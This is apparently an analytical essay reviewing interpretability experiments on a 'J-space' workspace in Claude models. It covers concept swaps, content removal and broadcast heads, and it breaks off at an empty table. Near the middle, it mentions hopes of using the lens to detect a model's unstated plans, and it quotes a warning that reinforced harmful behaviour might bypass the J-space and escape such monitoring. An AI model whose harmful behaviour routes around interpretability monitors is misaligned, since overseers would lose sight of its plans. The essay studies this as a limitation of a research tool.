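Let vₛ be the J-lens vector of the concept to take out and vₜ the vector of the concept to put in. The first step is to find how much of each vector the activation h contains. Dot products are not suitable for this, because the vectors of related concepts overlap and each score would include part of the other concept. Gurnee and colleagues therefore make the two vectors the columns of a matrix V and compute

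c = V⁺h

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the two amounts whose combination comes closest to h. They then exchange the two amounts and add the difference to the activation:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here σ(c) is c with its two entries in the opposite order.

Suppose vₛ = (1, 0, 0), vₜ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0.8, 5). Only vₜ has a nonzero second entry, so h must contain 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 unit of vₜ. That unit also supplies 0.6 of the first entry, which leaves 1.4 units of vₛ, so the coordinates are 1.4 and 1. Swapping them gives 1 unit of vₛ and 1.4 units of vₜ, which add up to (1.84, 1.12, 0). Neither vector affects the third entry, so h′ = (1.84, 1.12, 5).

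The swap changes the dot products of h with vₛ and vₜ from 2 and 1.84 to 1.84 and 2. This reverses the order of the two concepts in the readout, though the activation has hardly moved.

In the formula, the size of the swap depends on the difference between the two amounts, so if an activation contains almost none of either concept, exchanging them changes almost nothing. Researchers can multiply the added term by a factor α to make the swap stronger. In the example, α = 2 gives (1.68, 1.44, 5). They usually make the swap at many positions and in many layers, because a later layer could otherwise write the old concept back.

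### The language of a passage

The first of the two central experiments used eight short passages whose language is obvious but never stated. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model several tasks that all depend in some way on the language, and swapped the true language for another at the tokens of the question. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
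|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. Across the eight passages, answers to questions like the first four changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while continuing the text and detecting a foreign sentence were hardly affected. The label was about equally readable in all conditions, so the tasks differed in whether they used it.

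The first row is the least surprising, because the vector for "French" is defined as a direction that makes the model more likely to say "French". The next three rows are much better evidence, because the model never says "French" in them. It looks up an author, a greeting and a currency, and each lookup uses the false language as its input.

The two unchanged tasks are harder to interpret. Every word of the passage is evidence that the next one should be Spanish, and attention heads can still read the passage after a swap at the question's tokens. Suppose the model's odds are 10,000 to 1 for a Spanish continuation over a French one, but only 20 to 1 for the answer "Spanish" over "French". A swap that multiplies the odds for French by 100 would reverse the answer, to 5 to 1 for French, but leave the continuation at 100 to 1 for Spanish. The model would still continue the passage in Spanish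 even though the swap had affected both tasks equally. Measuring the change in the odds, or strengthening the swap in steps, would show whether this happened.

Still, the Spanish passage was available to the model in every condition. When the model had to name an author, its attention heads could have drawn on the Spanish words instead of the false label, but they did not. The swap therefore shows that the tasks differ in what they rely on, even if it also has a small effect on continuation.

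If the model had done the detection task by comparing the label for the main text with the label for the inserted sentence, the swap would have made both labels "French" and the model should have answered "No". It still noticed the change, so it must have used another method. That method could also involve the J-space, for example through a representation of "foreign" or "switch", which swapping Spanish and French would leave unchanged. When a task still works after a swap, this shows only that the task doesn't depend on the swapped concept. It may still depend on other readable content.

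### A count that appears when asked for

The second central experiment again uses text whose lines all have about the same width. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eleven passages and asked it to continue the text, state the number of characters in a line, or give only the first letter of that number. They applied the swap at every position, replacing each number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

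When the model continued one of these passages, its readouts contained no numbers, and the swap did not move its line breaks. When it had to state the count, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the swap changed its answer from "46" to "65". An exact replacement would have given 66, so the swap was only approximate. When it had to give only the first letter of the count, the swap changed "F", for "forty", to "S", for "sixty". The same pattern held across the eleven passages.

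The first-letter task is the most informative, for the same reason as the questions about authors and currencies. The model never writes a number, so the swap cannot have worked by making it more likely to write one. A further operation used the count in the J-space to find its first letter.

The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because no count was readable while the model was wrapping lines. The swap therefore presumably exchanged amounts close to zero, which would change very little no matter how the model uses such content. The result adds little to the finding that no numbers appeared in the readout. A better test would add a false count at high strength during wrapping and check whether the breaks move.

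The language experiment does not have this problem, because "Spanish" was readable throughout, so the swap had something to change. The count experiment avoids the main problem with the language experiment, because the researchers intervened at every position. The two experiments therefore support each other, though neither is conclusive alone. Dehaene and Naccache consider the count experiment a neat demonstration of how the same information can pass from an automatic regime to an accessible one when a task requires it.

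### Which part of a concept the model reports

Both experiments change J-lens vectors, so they cannot show whether another direction representing the same concept would have worked just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took concept vectors they had built from the model's activations without the lens and split each into a J-space component and a remainder.

The model was asked to think of something in one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. In one trial it had picked soccer, and swapping the J-lens vector for soccer with the one for rugby made it say "Rugby". For each swap, the researchers chose a new item from outside the model's ten most likely answers and counted the swap as successful if that item rose into the top five. Swaps succeeded on 88 percent of trials with J-lens vectors, 59 percent with the J-space components of the concept vectors, and 5 percent with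 the remainders of the concept vectors.

Even that 5 percent could have gone through the J-space, because later layers might recognise rugby from the remainder, write it into the J-space and report it from there. The researchers blocked this route by clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates to their values in an undisturbed run, at every position and layer. The remainder then had no effect.

The gap between 59 and 5 can be misleading, partly because the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size. The J-space component accounts for only 6 to 7 percent of a concept vector's variance, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. Giving both parts equal size enlarges it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The comparison shows that the J-space component has much more effect than the remainder at equal size, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes in normal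 operation.

The other reason is that the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. The remainder is what is left of a concept after the researchers remove the directions most closely tied to words, so we would expect it to be worse at producing a word. A fairer test of privilege needs a task in which the model uses the concept without naming it.

### Planted thoughts

In the injected-thought experiment, the researchers tell the model that they may have planted a thought in its activations and ask what, if anything, it detects. When they planted nothing but began the model's reply with a claim to have detected something, the most likely next word was "elephant". "Elephant" was also near the top of the J-lens list well before the reply, at a comma in the user's message. This suggested that the model was retrieving its answer from what its J-space had contained while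 it was reading the question.

Gurnee and colleagues added a single J-lens vector to the activations in the user's message. When they added the vector for lightning, the model produced the word "lightning" at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought, and not earlier. In a test with 100 concepts, the model named the added concept in most trials. The J-space components of concept vectors worked nearly as well as J-lens vectors. The remainders of the concept vectors produced few reports even at several times the strength, and almost none with the clamp in place.

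The timing is the important part of this result, because a vector that simply pushed the model towards a word should have had some effect as soon as the reply began. Instead, the concept stayed available and affected the output only when the task called for it, which is what "verbalizable" is meant to capture. The experiment is less informative about introspection, because if a reply opens with the claim that there is a thought, the model only has to fill in which one. It can do that without being able to tell that anything unusual has happened.

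The clamp is also easier to interpret here than in the sports experiment, where it held the J-space at its original values. Those values included soccer, so the remainder for rugby had to compete with an intact representation of the old answer. Here the planted concept was normally absent, so the clamp mostly kept it out of the J-space.

### Changing an unspoken step

Multi-step questions are the fairer test of privilege because the swapped concept is in neither the question nor the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers "8". When researchers replace the concept "spider" with "ant", it answers "6". On 50 such questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54 percent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps that used directions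 from the logit lens or the tuned lens succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

The step can also be a planned rhyme rather than a fact. The model completed a couplet whose first line ends in "night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". "Fight" was in the readout at the start of the second line, and replacing it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model was using the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

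In another case, the model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, was told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to choose again. The readout at the end of the prompt contained words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping this content between the two prompts reversed both choices. Neel Nanda finds this example particularly compelling because he sees no good reason for the model to represent "switch" at a full stop unless it is working out what to do next.

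Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of an intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. It also counts against a simpler explanation for the spider result, that the vector for "spider" contains a little of "8" and the vector for "ant" a little of "6". In that case the swap would change the answer directly, without any reasoning from the animal to its legs, and swapping the animals should work at the same depth as swapping the numbers.

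Nanda considers a related possibility, that France and Paris share a general "Frenchness" that the model combines with a direction for capital cities. He thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely for Claude. But in his own tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects the facts Qwen could handle were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. The evidence that models reason through an unspoken step is therefore stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

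Arithmetic gives more control, because the researchers can replace different intermediate results with the same number. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 computes 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the most likely answer (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the most likely (63 × 2 + 7). The answer therefore depended on which operations remained. If 63 had simply pushed the model towards an associated number, both swaps should have favoured the same answer.

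A separate test on Opus 4.5 supports this without using J-lens vectors. The researchers averaged activations over many prompts with the same intermediate value and added the difference between two such averages at a single layer. Changing the value 21 worked at around 71 percent of the model's depth, changing 42 at around 79 percent, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. Each number reaches the top of the J-lens list at the same depth where changing it worked.

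In the first addition, however, swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number had essentially no effect on Sonnet's answer, although swapping their sum changed it. The researchers conclude that this addition takes place outside the J-space. The number 17 did appear in the J-space, but the addition apparently did not depend on it. Sorting whole tasks into routine and flexible ones is therefore misleading, because a single problem can contain a routine step that does not rely on the J-space representations of its inputs and a later step that does.

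To compare the two parts of a representation, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each unspoken concept from prompts that implied it in different ways and asked different things about it. The J-space component typically accounted for 10 to 15 percent of a probe's variance. They then repeated the swaps on 90 two-step questions:

| Test | J-lens vectors | J-space component | Remainder | Remainder with clamp |
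|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item (new item in the top five) | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step question (new answer ranked first) | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The second row is better evidence that the J-space is privileged, because the model uses the concept without outputting it. But the gap is smaller in this row. The remainder alone redirected more than a quarter of the answers, even under a stricter standard of success that required the new answer to come first.

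The drop from 28 to 6 percent suggests that most of this effect went through the J-space, with later layers rebuilding the concept there. But besides blocking that route, the clamp keeps the original concept in the J-space at full strength. If the researchers swap the unspoken concept in the remainder from China to France, the J-space still holds China. The 6 percent figure therefore shows that the J-space nearly always determines the answer when the two parts hold different concepts. To test whether the remainder could produce the answer by itself, the researchers would have to hold the J-space at a neutral value that favours neither country.

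### Naming a concept and avoiding it

At the suggestion of Dehaene and Naccache, the researchers also adapted a psychology test in which people must avoid a response they have been primed to give. People can give a primed response without being conscious of what primed it, but deliberately avoiding it is usually taken as a sign of conscious processing.

In one prompt, the model reads "Their trip included croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron tower" and must name either the country the sentence describes or a country it does not describe. Gurnee and colleagues kept 63 items on which the model did both reliably, giving the implied concept a probability of at least 0.85 when asked to name it and at most 0.15 when asked to avoid it. They then removed the concept's J-lens vector either early in the workspace layers (38 to 54 percent of depth) or late (75 to 92 percent).

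Removing the concept in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as expected if these layers prepare the word. Removing it in early layers barely changed naming, but the model failed to avoid the concept about five times as often. Inhibiting another concept of the same category by an equal amount had a much smaller effect, so general disruption does not explain the result. The failure rate was low to begin with because the researchers had kept only items on which the model rarely failed.

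The result makes sense if the model needs to represent France early on in order to rule it out. But it complicates a simple division between tasks. Naming the implied country is a report, and in the language experiment, reports followed the J-space on nearly every trial. Here the model could still name the country after losing the concept from the early workspace layers. Perhaps later layers rebuild the concept from what remains, in time for naming but too late for avoidance. A clamp on the later layers could test this. Whether a task depends on a concept's J-space representation can vary with depth, so a claim that it does is incomplete without specifying the layers.

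### Could routine tasks be using a spare copy?

The article *J-Space* explains the language result by proposing two routes for the same fact. One supports automatic language processing, and the other makes "Spanish" available for report and reasoning. The swap disrupts only the second. On this reading, the theory includes some redundancy, since the model has the information in two forms and routine tasks use the one that the lens does not pick out.

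Redundancy could also undermine the theory, because the model might normally use the J-space representation to continue a passage and fall back on another one only when the two disagree. A Spanish continuation after the swap therefore shows that the model can continue the passage without relying on the J-space label, but not that it ordinarily does so.

The count experiment is less open to this objection. During wrapping there was no readable count to fall back from, and the lens can evidently read counts, because it did so when the question changed. The label for a passage's language was present in every task, so swapping it cannot decide between the two explanations.

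The reverse experiment, together with the existing result, could show that each form controls its own tasks. Researchers would change the language in the remainder while clamping the J-space, then check whether the continuation turns French while the model still reports Spanish. The earlier study of the character-counting circuit provides part of this evidence, since removing the count's dimensions disrupted line breaking, but it used an older model without asking it to report the count. If the model derives the reportable count from the routine one, an early change would affect both, so researchers would have to intervene after the J-space version had formed.

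A failed swap can also mean that the researchers changed the wrong direction. Swaps of small number words mostly fail to redirect answers about those numbers, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether the model handles them outside the workspace or represents them along directions that the J-lens vectors miss. Nanda expects errors in the lens to matter more for interventions than for reading, because removing a vector takes away only part of the concept. The language experiment partly guards against this problem, because the vectors that failed to change the continuation did change the answers to questions about the same passage. Those vectors must therefore capture at least one form of the concept that the model uses.

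### The danger of a circular definition

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as an operational definition of automatic processing in a language model, though it only partly matches what counts as automatic in people. This definition would make the main finding true by definition, because no experiment could find an automatic task that depends on the J-space.

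The experiments partly avoid this problem because the researchers chose tasks for which the distinction seemed clear. A language model gets most of its training in continuing text, whereas only the question specifies that it should look up the currency that goes with an unnamed language. The results could have contradicted these expectations. Detecting a foreign sentence is harder to classify because the model has to follow an explicit instruction and answer a question about the text. If its answer had changed with the swap, the task could easily have been called flexible, and a classification this loose can be made to fit almost any result afterwards.

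The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space. Their working criterion is that a computation uses the J-space when an intermediate result has to go to whatever operation the context specifies. This fits the tasks about authors, currencies and first letters well. It doesn't explain why the early layers matter for avoiding a country but not for naming it, and it doesn't help predict what happens in intermediate cases, such as answering a kind of question that was fairly common in training.

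This problem is separate from Erik Hoel's objection in The Intrinsic Perspective, which concerns the lens as a measure of consciousness. The swaps could have failed, because the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that exchanging "Spanish" and "French" will change the model's answer from pesetas to francs.

To avoid defining "automatic" circularly, researchers need a criterion they can apply without the lens. Practice is an obvious candidate, since Baars's theory predicts that a practised skill no longer needs the workspace. Researchers could take a task that depends on the J-space, such as giving the first letter of a line's character count, train a model on many thousands of examples, and repeat the swap at intervals. If practice builds a dedicated circuit, the swap should gradually lose its effect while the model stays accurate. If the answers still follow the swap however much the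 model practises, independence from the J-space is a poor definition of "automatic".

The outcome would also matter for safety, because researchers hope to use the lens to notice a model's unstated plans. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space once training has reinforced it often enough to give it its own circuit.

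## Removing the readable content altogether

The swap experiments changed one concept at a time, on tasks that seemed clearly routine or clearly flexible. If the J-space carries intermediate results for flexible tasks in general, suppressing most of its contents at once should impair performance on many of those tasks but not on routine ones. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with fourteen tasks and a sample of ordinary text.

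### How the removal works

At every token position and every layer in a chosen band, the researchers find the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors and remove the residual stream's component along each of them. The later layers then work with what is left. For a single vector v of length 1, the operation is

h′ = h − (v · h)v

If v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 5), their dot product is 2, so subtracting 2v from h gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 5), which is perpendicular to v. A neuron that reads only along v now gets no input, while one that reads only the third entry gets the same input as before.

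The researchers first run the model without removing anything, then exempt its ten most likely output tokens from removal. Removing "8" just as the model is about to write "8" would spoil the answer without showing anything about the reasoning behind it.

They use three strengths of removal (light, medium and heavy), which cover different ranges of layers, and a control that removes random directions over the medium range. They first checked the method on two-step questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The intact model gets nearly all of these right, and heavy removal brings its accuracy close to zero.

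Even heavy removal leaves some content in the J-space. It removes ten directions, some of which may be near-duplicates, while about 25 are typically active. Concepts without a single-token name can also survive. If the model can still do a task after the removal, its performance may therefore depend on readable content that the procedure missed.

### Fourteen tasks

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score at or near that of the intact model, even under heavy removal | Classifying sentiment; judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA); finding the odd one out; multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU); finding an answer in a given passage (SQuAD) |
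| Score well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, when intact | Two-step questions; translation; completing analogies; summarising; writing sonnets; decoding a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet; trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
| Depends on how the model answers | School maths problems (GSM8K), answered directly or with written steps |

Removing the J-space affected Sonnet unevenly, with five of its fourteen task scores hardly changing and seven falling well below Haiku's. If the removal had simply made Sonnet a weaker model, its scores should have moved towards Haiku's on every task. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that without its J-space, the model can still parse text, classify it and extract parts of it, but can no longer work out an abstract description of the context and generate text that depends on it. They also say the removal left most capabilities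 intact, which is hard to reconcile with only five tasks being essentially unaffected.

Some tasks don't fit a simple division between routine and flexible processing. Elsewhere in the same study, the researchers give recalling a single fact as an example of automatic processing, yet performance on TriviaQA collapses. Trivia questions often describe their subject indirectly, so some may contain a hidden extra step, but that would need checking question by question. Finding the odd one out survives even heavy removal, although the model has to work out what the other items have in common without being told, which people would probably do deliberately.

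Translation is easier to reconcile with the theory. Claude is well practiced at it, but the prompt specifies the target language, so the meaning of the text has to reach an operation that the context selects. But a similar argument could apply to almost any task with an instruction, including the tasks that survived the removal.

### Writing down the steps

Removing the readable content harmed Sonnet's performance on the maths problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps replace internal storage. To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, the model has to carry 21 and then 42 inside a single forward pass. If it writes "4 + 17 = 21" first, attention heads can retrieve the 21 from the text even if the J-space no longer holds it.

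Neel Nanda emphasises another benefit of written reasoning. It lets a model carry out many more steps in sequence, because each written result becomes input for another forward pass. Nanda argues that this gives models an incentive to write down their intermediate results, especially on the hardest tasks. The two benefits are difficult to separate, because the same written token both stores the number and makes it available for another pass.

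The exception for likely outputs may also contribute to the contrast. When the model is about to write "21", that token is presumably among its ten most likely outputs, so the procedure leaves it in place, but the procedure can remove 21 when the model answers directly and 21 is an intermediate result that it never writes. Researchers could avoid this problem by putting the finished working into the prompt and asking only for the last step, so that the model has the stored results without having written any of them under the exception.

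### What ordinary text loses

The researchers also removed the readable content while the model processed documents resembling its training data, and checked how often its most likely next token stayed the same. At most positions, this affected the prediction much less than it did on the two-step questions.

Where the removal did change the prediction, the model had usually inferred something that the text did not state. In one case, the next word depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. After the removal, the model's continuation was still fluent and plausible, but it was generic and no longer reflected the nationality. In other cases, the model lost track of the topic of a clinical paper or the historical setting of a speech. The ten removed vectors often belonged to words related to the lost information.

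These examples suggest that predicting ordinary text sometimes takes more than routine processing. They also show why an average over positions is hard to interpret. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word or the "of" in "as a matter of fact", and the model would probably still predict them correctly after almost any moderate disturbance. A better test would compare positions that depend on an unstated inference with positions that don't, choosing ones where the intact model is equally confident.

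### Other things the impaired tasks have in common

Flexibility is only one possible explanation for the pattern in the battery, and answer length is one of the easier alternatives to rule out. An early mistake in a sonnet, summary or translation can spoil what follows, but two-step questions and analogies also collapse, and their answers are short. Written maths solutions hold up better than direct answers even though they are longer.

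Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues also counts against length. They removed the ten strongest directions between 38 and 54 percent of depth while Sonnet wrote short stories, and a grading model judged the stories only slightly worse. The contrast with sonnets makes sense if the J-space holds planned rhymes, as the swap of "fight" for "light" suggested. The two experiments may also differ in how many layers they disrupt.

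The number of steps is a more serious alternative explanation. Suppose a removal damages every step of a computation equally, and each step then succeeds 70 percent of the time. A one-step task will succeed 70 percent of the time and a two-step task only 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7), even though the damage isn't specific to combining steps. This can't easily explain a score near zero, however. For two-step accuracy to fall to 5 percent, each step would have to succeed only about 22 percent of the time. That much damage should be obvious on one-step tasks, and it is on TriviaQA but not on the exam questions.

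Difficulty for people does not fit the pattern well, since many would find a university-level exam harder than an analogy. How close the intact model is to failing matters more. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models have often failed two-step questions without written reasoning even when they could answer each step separately, although the evidence is mixed and larger models may do better. Sonnet gets nearly all of the two-step questions in the battery right, but it could be getting them right by a small margin. Its confidence in the correct answers would measure that margin better than its accuracy does.

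The alternative explanation that fits best is that the tasks differ in whether the model chooses an answer or has to produce one. In all five tasks that survive, the answer is one of a few labels or is already in the prompt, while in all seven that collapse, the model has to come up with the answer. This would explain why exam questions survive and trivia questions do not, even though both require factual knowledge. A damaged memory may be good enough to recognise the right answer among four but not to produce it.

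The exception for likely outputs probably adds to this difference. In a multiple-choice question, the letters A to D are likely to be among the ten spared tokens, so the procedure removes none of the possible answers. An open question has far more than ten possible answers, so the procedure can't exempt them all. Asking the same trivia questions with and without four options would show how much of the pattern comes from the format.

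### Is the damage specific to the J-space?

Removing anything from a network can do harm, so the choice of control matters. Removing ten random directions is a weak control unless researchers also match the size of the change. In a space with d dimensions, k random directions contain on average k/d of an activation's squared length, which is 0.2 percent when d = 5,000 and k = 10. If the ten strongest J-lens directions contain 5 percent, that is 25 times as much squared length, so removing them moves the activation five times as far.

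Gurnee and colleagues did control for the size of the change in an experiment on how Claude describes experience. They asked Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to narrate their stream of consciousness, and removed the same early band of J-space content as in the story experiment. The models still wrote fluently, but more mechanically and with much less talk of feeling or sensing. Equally large changes in other directions had little effect. This is good evidence that the J-space directions matter, although the experiment concerns style rather than reasoning. Removing more directions, or removing them in later layers, tended to make the responses incoherent, so some of the losses in the battery could be general damage. The battery compares the removal with an intact smaller model, not with changes of equal size.

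Results from open models are mixed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that a Qwen model kept 64 percent of its correct answers after removal of the ten J-lens directions that best reconstruct each activation, compared with 97 percent after removal of ten directions for random words. Removing only the direction for the concept the question was about reduced the figure to 72 percent, so most of the loss may have come from that one concept.

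*JLence*, a small reproduction run on a Mac, compared removing J-space directions with removing the same number of random ones and concluded that the effect was not selective in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For Gemma 2 9B, it used a fixed set of 40 directions instead of choosing new ones at each position:

| What was removed | Drop in multi-step reasoning | Drop in automatic abilities |
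|---|---|---|
| J-space directions | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| Random directions | 31.8% | 42.9% |

The first column supports this conclusion, since removing J-space directions and removing random ones hurt reasoning about equally. But selectivity depends on how the damage to reasoning compares with the damage to automatic abilities. Removing J-space directions hurt reasoning twice as much as automatic abilities, while removing random directions hurt automatic abilities more. This pattern is in the direction the workspace account predicts, though one rough experiment on one model cannot establish it. When *JLence* chose directions separately for each input, as Gurnee and colleagues did, reasoning did not collapse in two smaller Qwen models, and removing random directions did at least as much harm.

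### What a matched comparison would need

To isolate flexibility, researchers would need pairs of tasks that differ in little else. The two tasks in a pair should have the same answer in the same format, and the intact model should be equally confident in both. For example, "the number of legs on a spider" and "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs" have the same answer, but only the second requires the model to work out the animal. This adds a step, so a full design would also include routine tasks with several steps and flexible tasks with only one. Flexibility would then be the better explanation if the removal hurt the flexible tasks more at every number of steps. Each removal should also have a control of equal size.

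Matching existing test questions closely can leave few to work with. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) tried to pair mathematical reasoning problems with factual questions of almost the same length, and only 20 usable examples remained. The study then used a looser match, which kept more examples but still left differences in vocabulary and subject matter. Writing the pairs from scratch, as in the spider example, would avoid much of this loss of examples.

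### A first word that predicts the last

Dehaene and Naccache proposed an experiment that comes closer to a matched comparison. It is based on trace conditioning, in which a person or animal learns that one stimulus, such as a tone, predicts another, such as a puff of air to the eye. If the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives, people can learn the connection without being conscious of it. With a silent gap of one or two seconds, they learn it only with conscious access. Dehaene and Naccache attribute this to the need to keep the tone actively represented until the puff arrives, which in their theory requires the workspace.

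Jack Lindsey, who supervised the Anthropic study, suggested a version for Claude. The model sees sequences of words in which the first word determines the last. For example, "river" always comes last when "violin" comes first. A variable number of distracting words separates the two. In preliminary results, removing J-space content made the model worse at supplying the last word when the gap was longer, but not when the two words were adjacent. The missing word is the same in both cases, so its length and format cannot explain the difference. Dehaene and Naccache call the approach very promising.

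The reasoning behind the human experiment doesn't fully apply to language models, though. A person has to hold the tone in mind because it is gone, whereas an attention head can look up "violin" however many words have passed. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, this means the model's workspace doesn't need to maintain information over time.

A gap also changes what the model has to learn. When "river" directly follows "violin", the model can find an earlier "violin" and copy the next word. With distracting words in between, copying fails, and the model has to work out that the first word of a sequence determines its last. The removal might therefore impair the model's ability to use an abstract rule, not its ability to bridge a delay. Testing many gap lengths would help distinguish these explanations. If one distracting word impairs the model as much as ten, the rule is probably what matters.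 Impairment that grows steadily with the gap would mean that distance matters too. Another useful test would repeat "violin" just before "river" at the end of a long sequence, so that copying works again. If the removal then does no harm, the length of the sequence alone cannot be the problem.

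## How many parts of the network read the same content

The removal experiments suppressed many contents at once, so they could not show whether many parts of the network read any single one, as broadcast in the strict sense requires. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested for this in two ways. They changed one concept and compared the model's answers to different questions about it, and they used the weights to measure how strongly neurons and attention heads respond to particular directions.

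### One swap for many questions

The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences about France, such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". In each one they made the same lens-coordinate swap, exchanging France for China at every token position in a band of middle layers. The model completed the sentences with China's capital, language and continent. Because the swap was the same for every sentence, the computations behind all three answers must have depended on the same altered representation.

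The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. For each question, the researchers tried all 12 possible swaps among four members of the category, which gave 192 trials. A swap succeeded if the answer that fitted the new concept became the model's most likely output. This happened in 76 trials, or 40 percent, and in 101 trials when they doubled the strength of the swap.

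At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Month swaps sometimes succeeded, and animal swaps rarely did. After a failed swap, the model usually still gave the answer for the original concept, but the answer for the new one had often moved up the ranking. Many of these swaps therefore seem to have been too weak rather than in the wrong direction, which also explains why doubling the strength helped.

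Success also depended on how much of the original concept was in the activation before the exchange. Gurnee and colleagues measured this "workspace loading" as the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens vector in an undisturbed run. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest. This relationship is partly a result of the method, since exchanging two small amounts changes the activation little.

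The researchers offer two explanations for the number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for those words. The earlier arithmetic experiments support each explanation only in part. Swapping the 17 in a sum had no effect even though the lens could read it, but swapping the result of an addition did change the answer. A better test would swap small numbers using directions found without the lens. If a single swap of this kind changed the answers to all four number questions, small numbers would be broadcast in a form that the lens misses.

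The country results are good evidence that several tasks can use one representation, but weaker evidence about how many components read it. Neel Nanda describes how a model recalls facts about Michael Jordan. At the word "Jordan", MLP blocks retrieve much of the model's stored information about him, including basketball and Chicago, before the text has shown which fact is needed. Later components pick out the relevant one. If countries work the same way, a single group of neurons could respond to France and supply its capital, language and continent together. The swap would then change every answer even though only that group read the France representation.

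### How strongly neurons respond

The weights offer a more direct way to look for readers. For a direction v of length 1, Gurnee and colleagues define the MLP gain as the size of the next MLP block's output when v is its input, divided by the typical size for a random direction r:

gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP(r)‖

A gain of 1 means the block responds to v no more than to a random direction. For J-lens vectors, the gain was near 1 before the workspace layers, rose to about 10 within them and fell again in the last few layers. For comparison, the researchers measured the gain for the directions in which single neurons of the preceding layer write, and it stayed near 1 throughout. In real text, a block's response to v also depends on what else the activation contains, so the researchers treat the measure as a first approximation.

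A high gain can come from many readers or just one. If 100 neurons each respond with 0.1 and write in perpendicular directions, their combined output has a length of 1, the same as the output of a single neuron that responds with 1.

To see how connections are spread over neurons, the researchers sorted SAE features by lens kurtosis, which measures how sharply a feature points towards a few tokens. They took 2,000 features from each of six bands, ranging from the top 1 percent to the bottom half. For each neuron, they then found the feature that best matched its input weights. If alignment with the J-space made no difference, each band would contain the best match for about 17 percent of neurons. In the early workspace layers, the top band contained the best match for up to 42 percent and the bottom band for 6 percent, with the other four in order between them.

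The neurons' output weights followed the same order, but the preference was strongest in the late workspace layers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that many components read J-space content as soon as it forms, and that more components write to the J-space later, as the model prepares its output.

Each neuron in the 42 percent matches one of 2,000 features best, but different neurons may match different features, so they do not necessarily read the same content. A few features could also account for most of the matches.

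Another measurement, called tail energy, comes closer to counting the neurons that read a given direction. A neuron counts only if its weights match the direction better than they match 99.9 percent of random directions. In a layer with 10,000 neurons, about ten would pass this test for a random direction by chance. The researchers add up the squared cosine similarities of the neurons that pass, then divide by the same sum for random directions. J-lens vectors scored well above 1, and the directions of single neurons scored about 1.

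Even this score combines the number of readers with the strength of their connections. Suppose a random direction has ten readers with a cosine similarity of 0.05 each. A direction with 40 such readers scores 4, and so does one with ten readers at 0.1. The result therefore shows that J-lens vectors have more or stronger connections than chance would produce. Counting the neurons that pass the test would show whether they have more readers.

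### Attention heads that carry J-space content

Only attention heads can carry content from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues searched for "broadcast heads", which copy J-space content strongly and accurately, using only the weights that determine what a head copies. They scored every head in the workspace layers on two properties:

- Gain is the average size of the head's output for J-lens vectors, compared with its output for random directions.
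- Label preservation measures whether the output still identifies the input. If a head reads the vector for "spider", its output should be closer to that vector than to the vector for any other word. The head scores 1 if "spider" is the closest match, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The researchers compare the average with the head's score on random directions, so that a head that copies everything equally well gets no credit.

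They then ranked the heads on each property and judged each head by its worse rank. For example, a head that came third for gain but two hundredth for label preservation counted as two hundredth. They classed the best 1 percent as broadcast heads, most of which were in the first half of the workspace layers.

To test what these heads do, the researchers set their outputs to zero and compared the effect with removing equally many random heads from the same layers:

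| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
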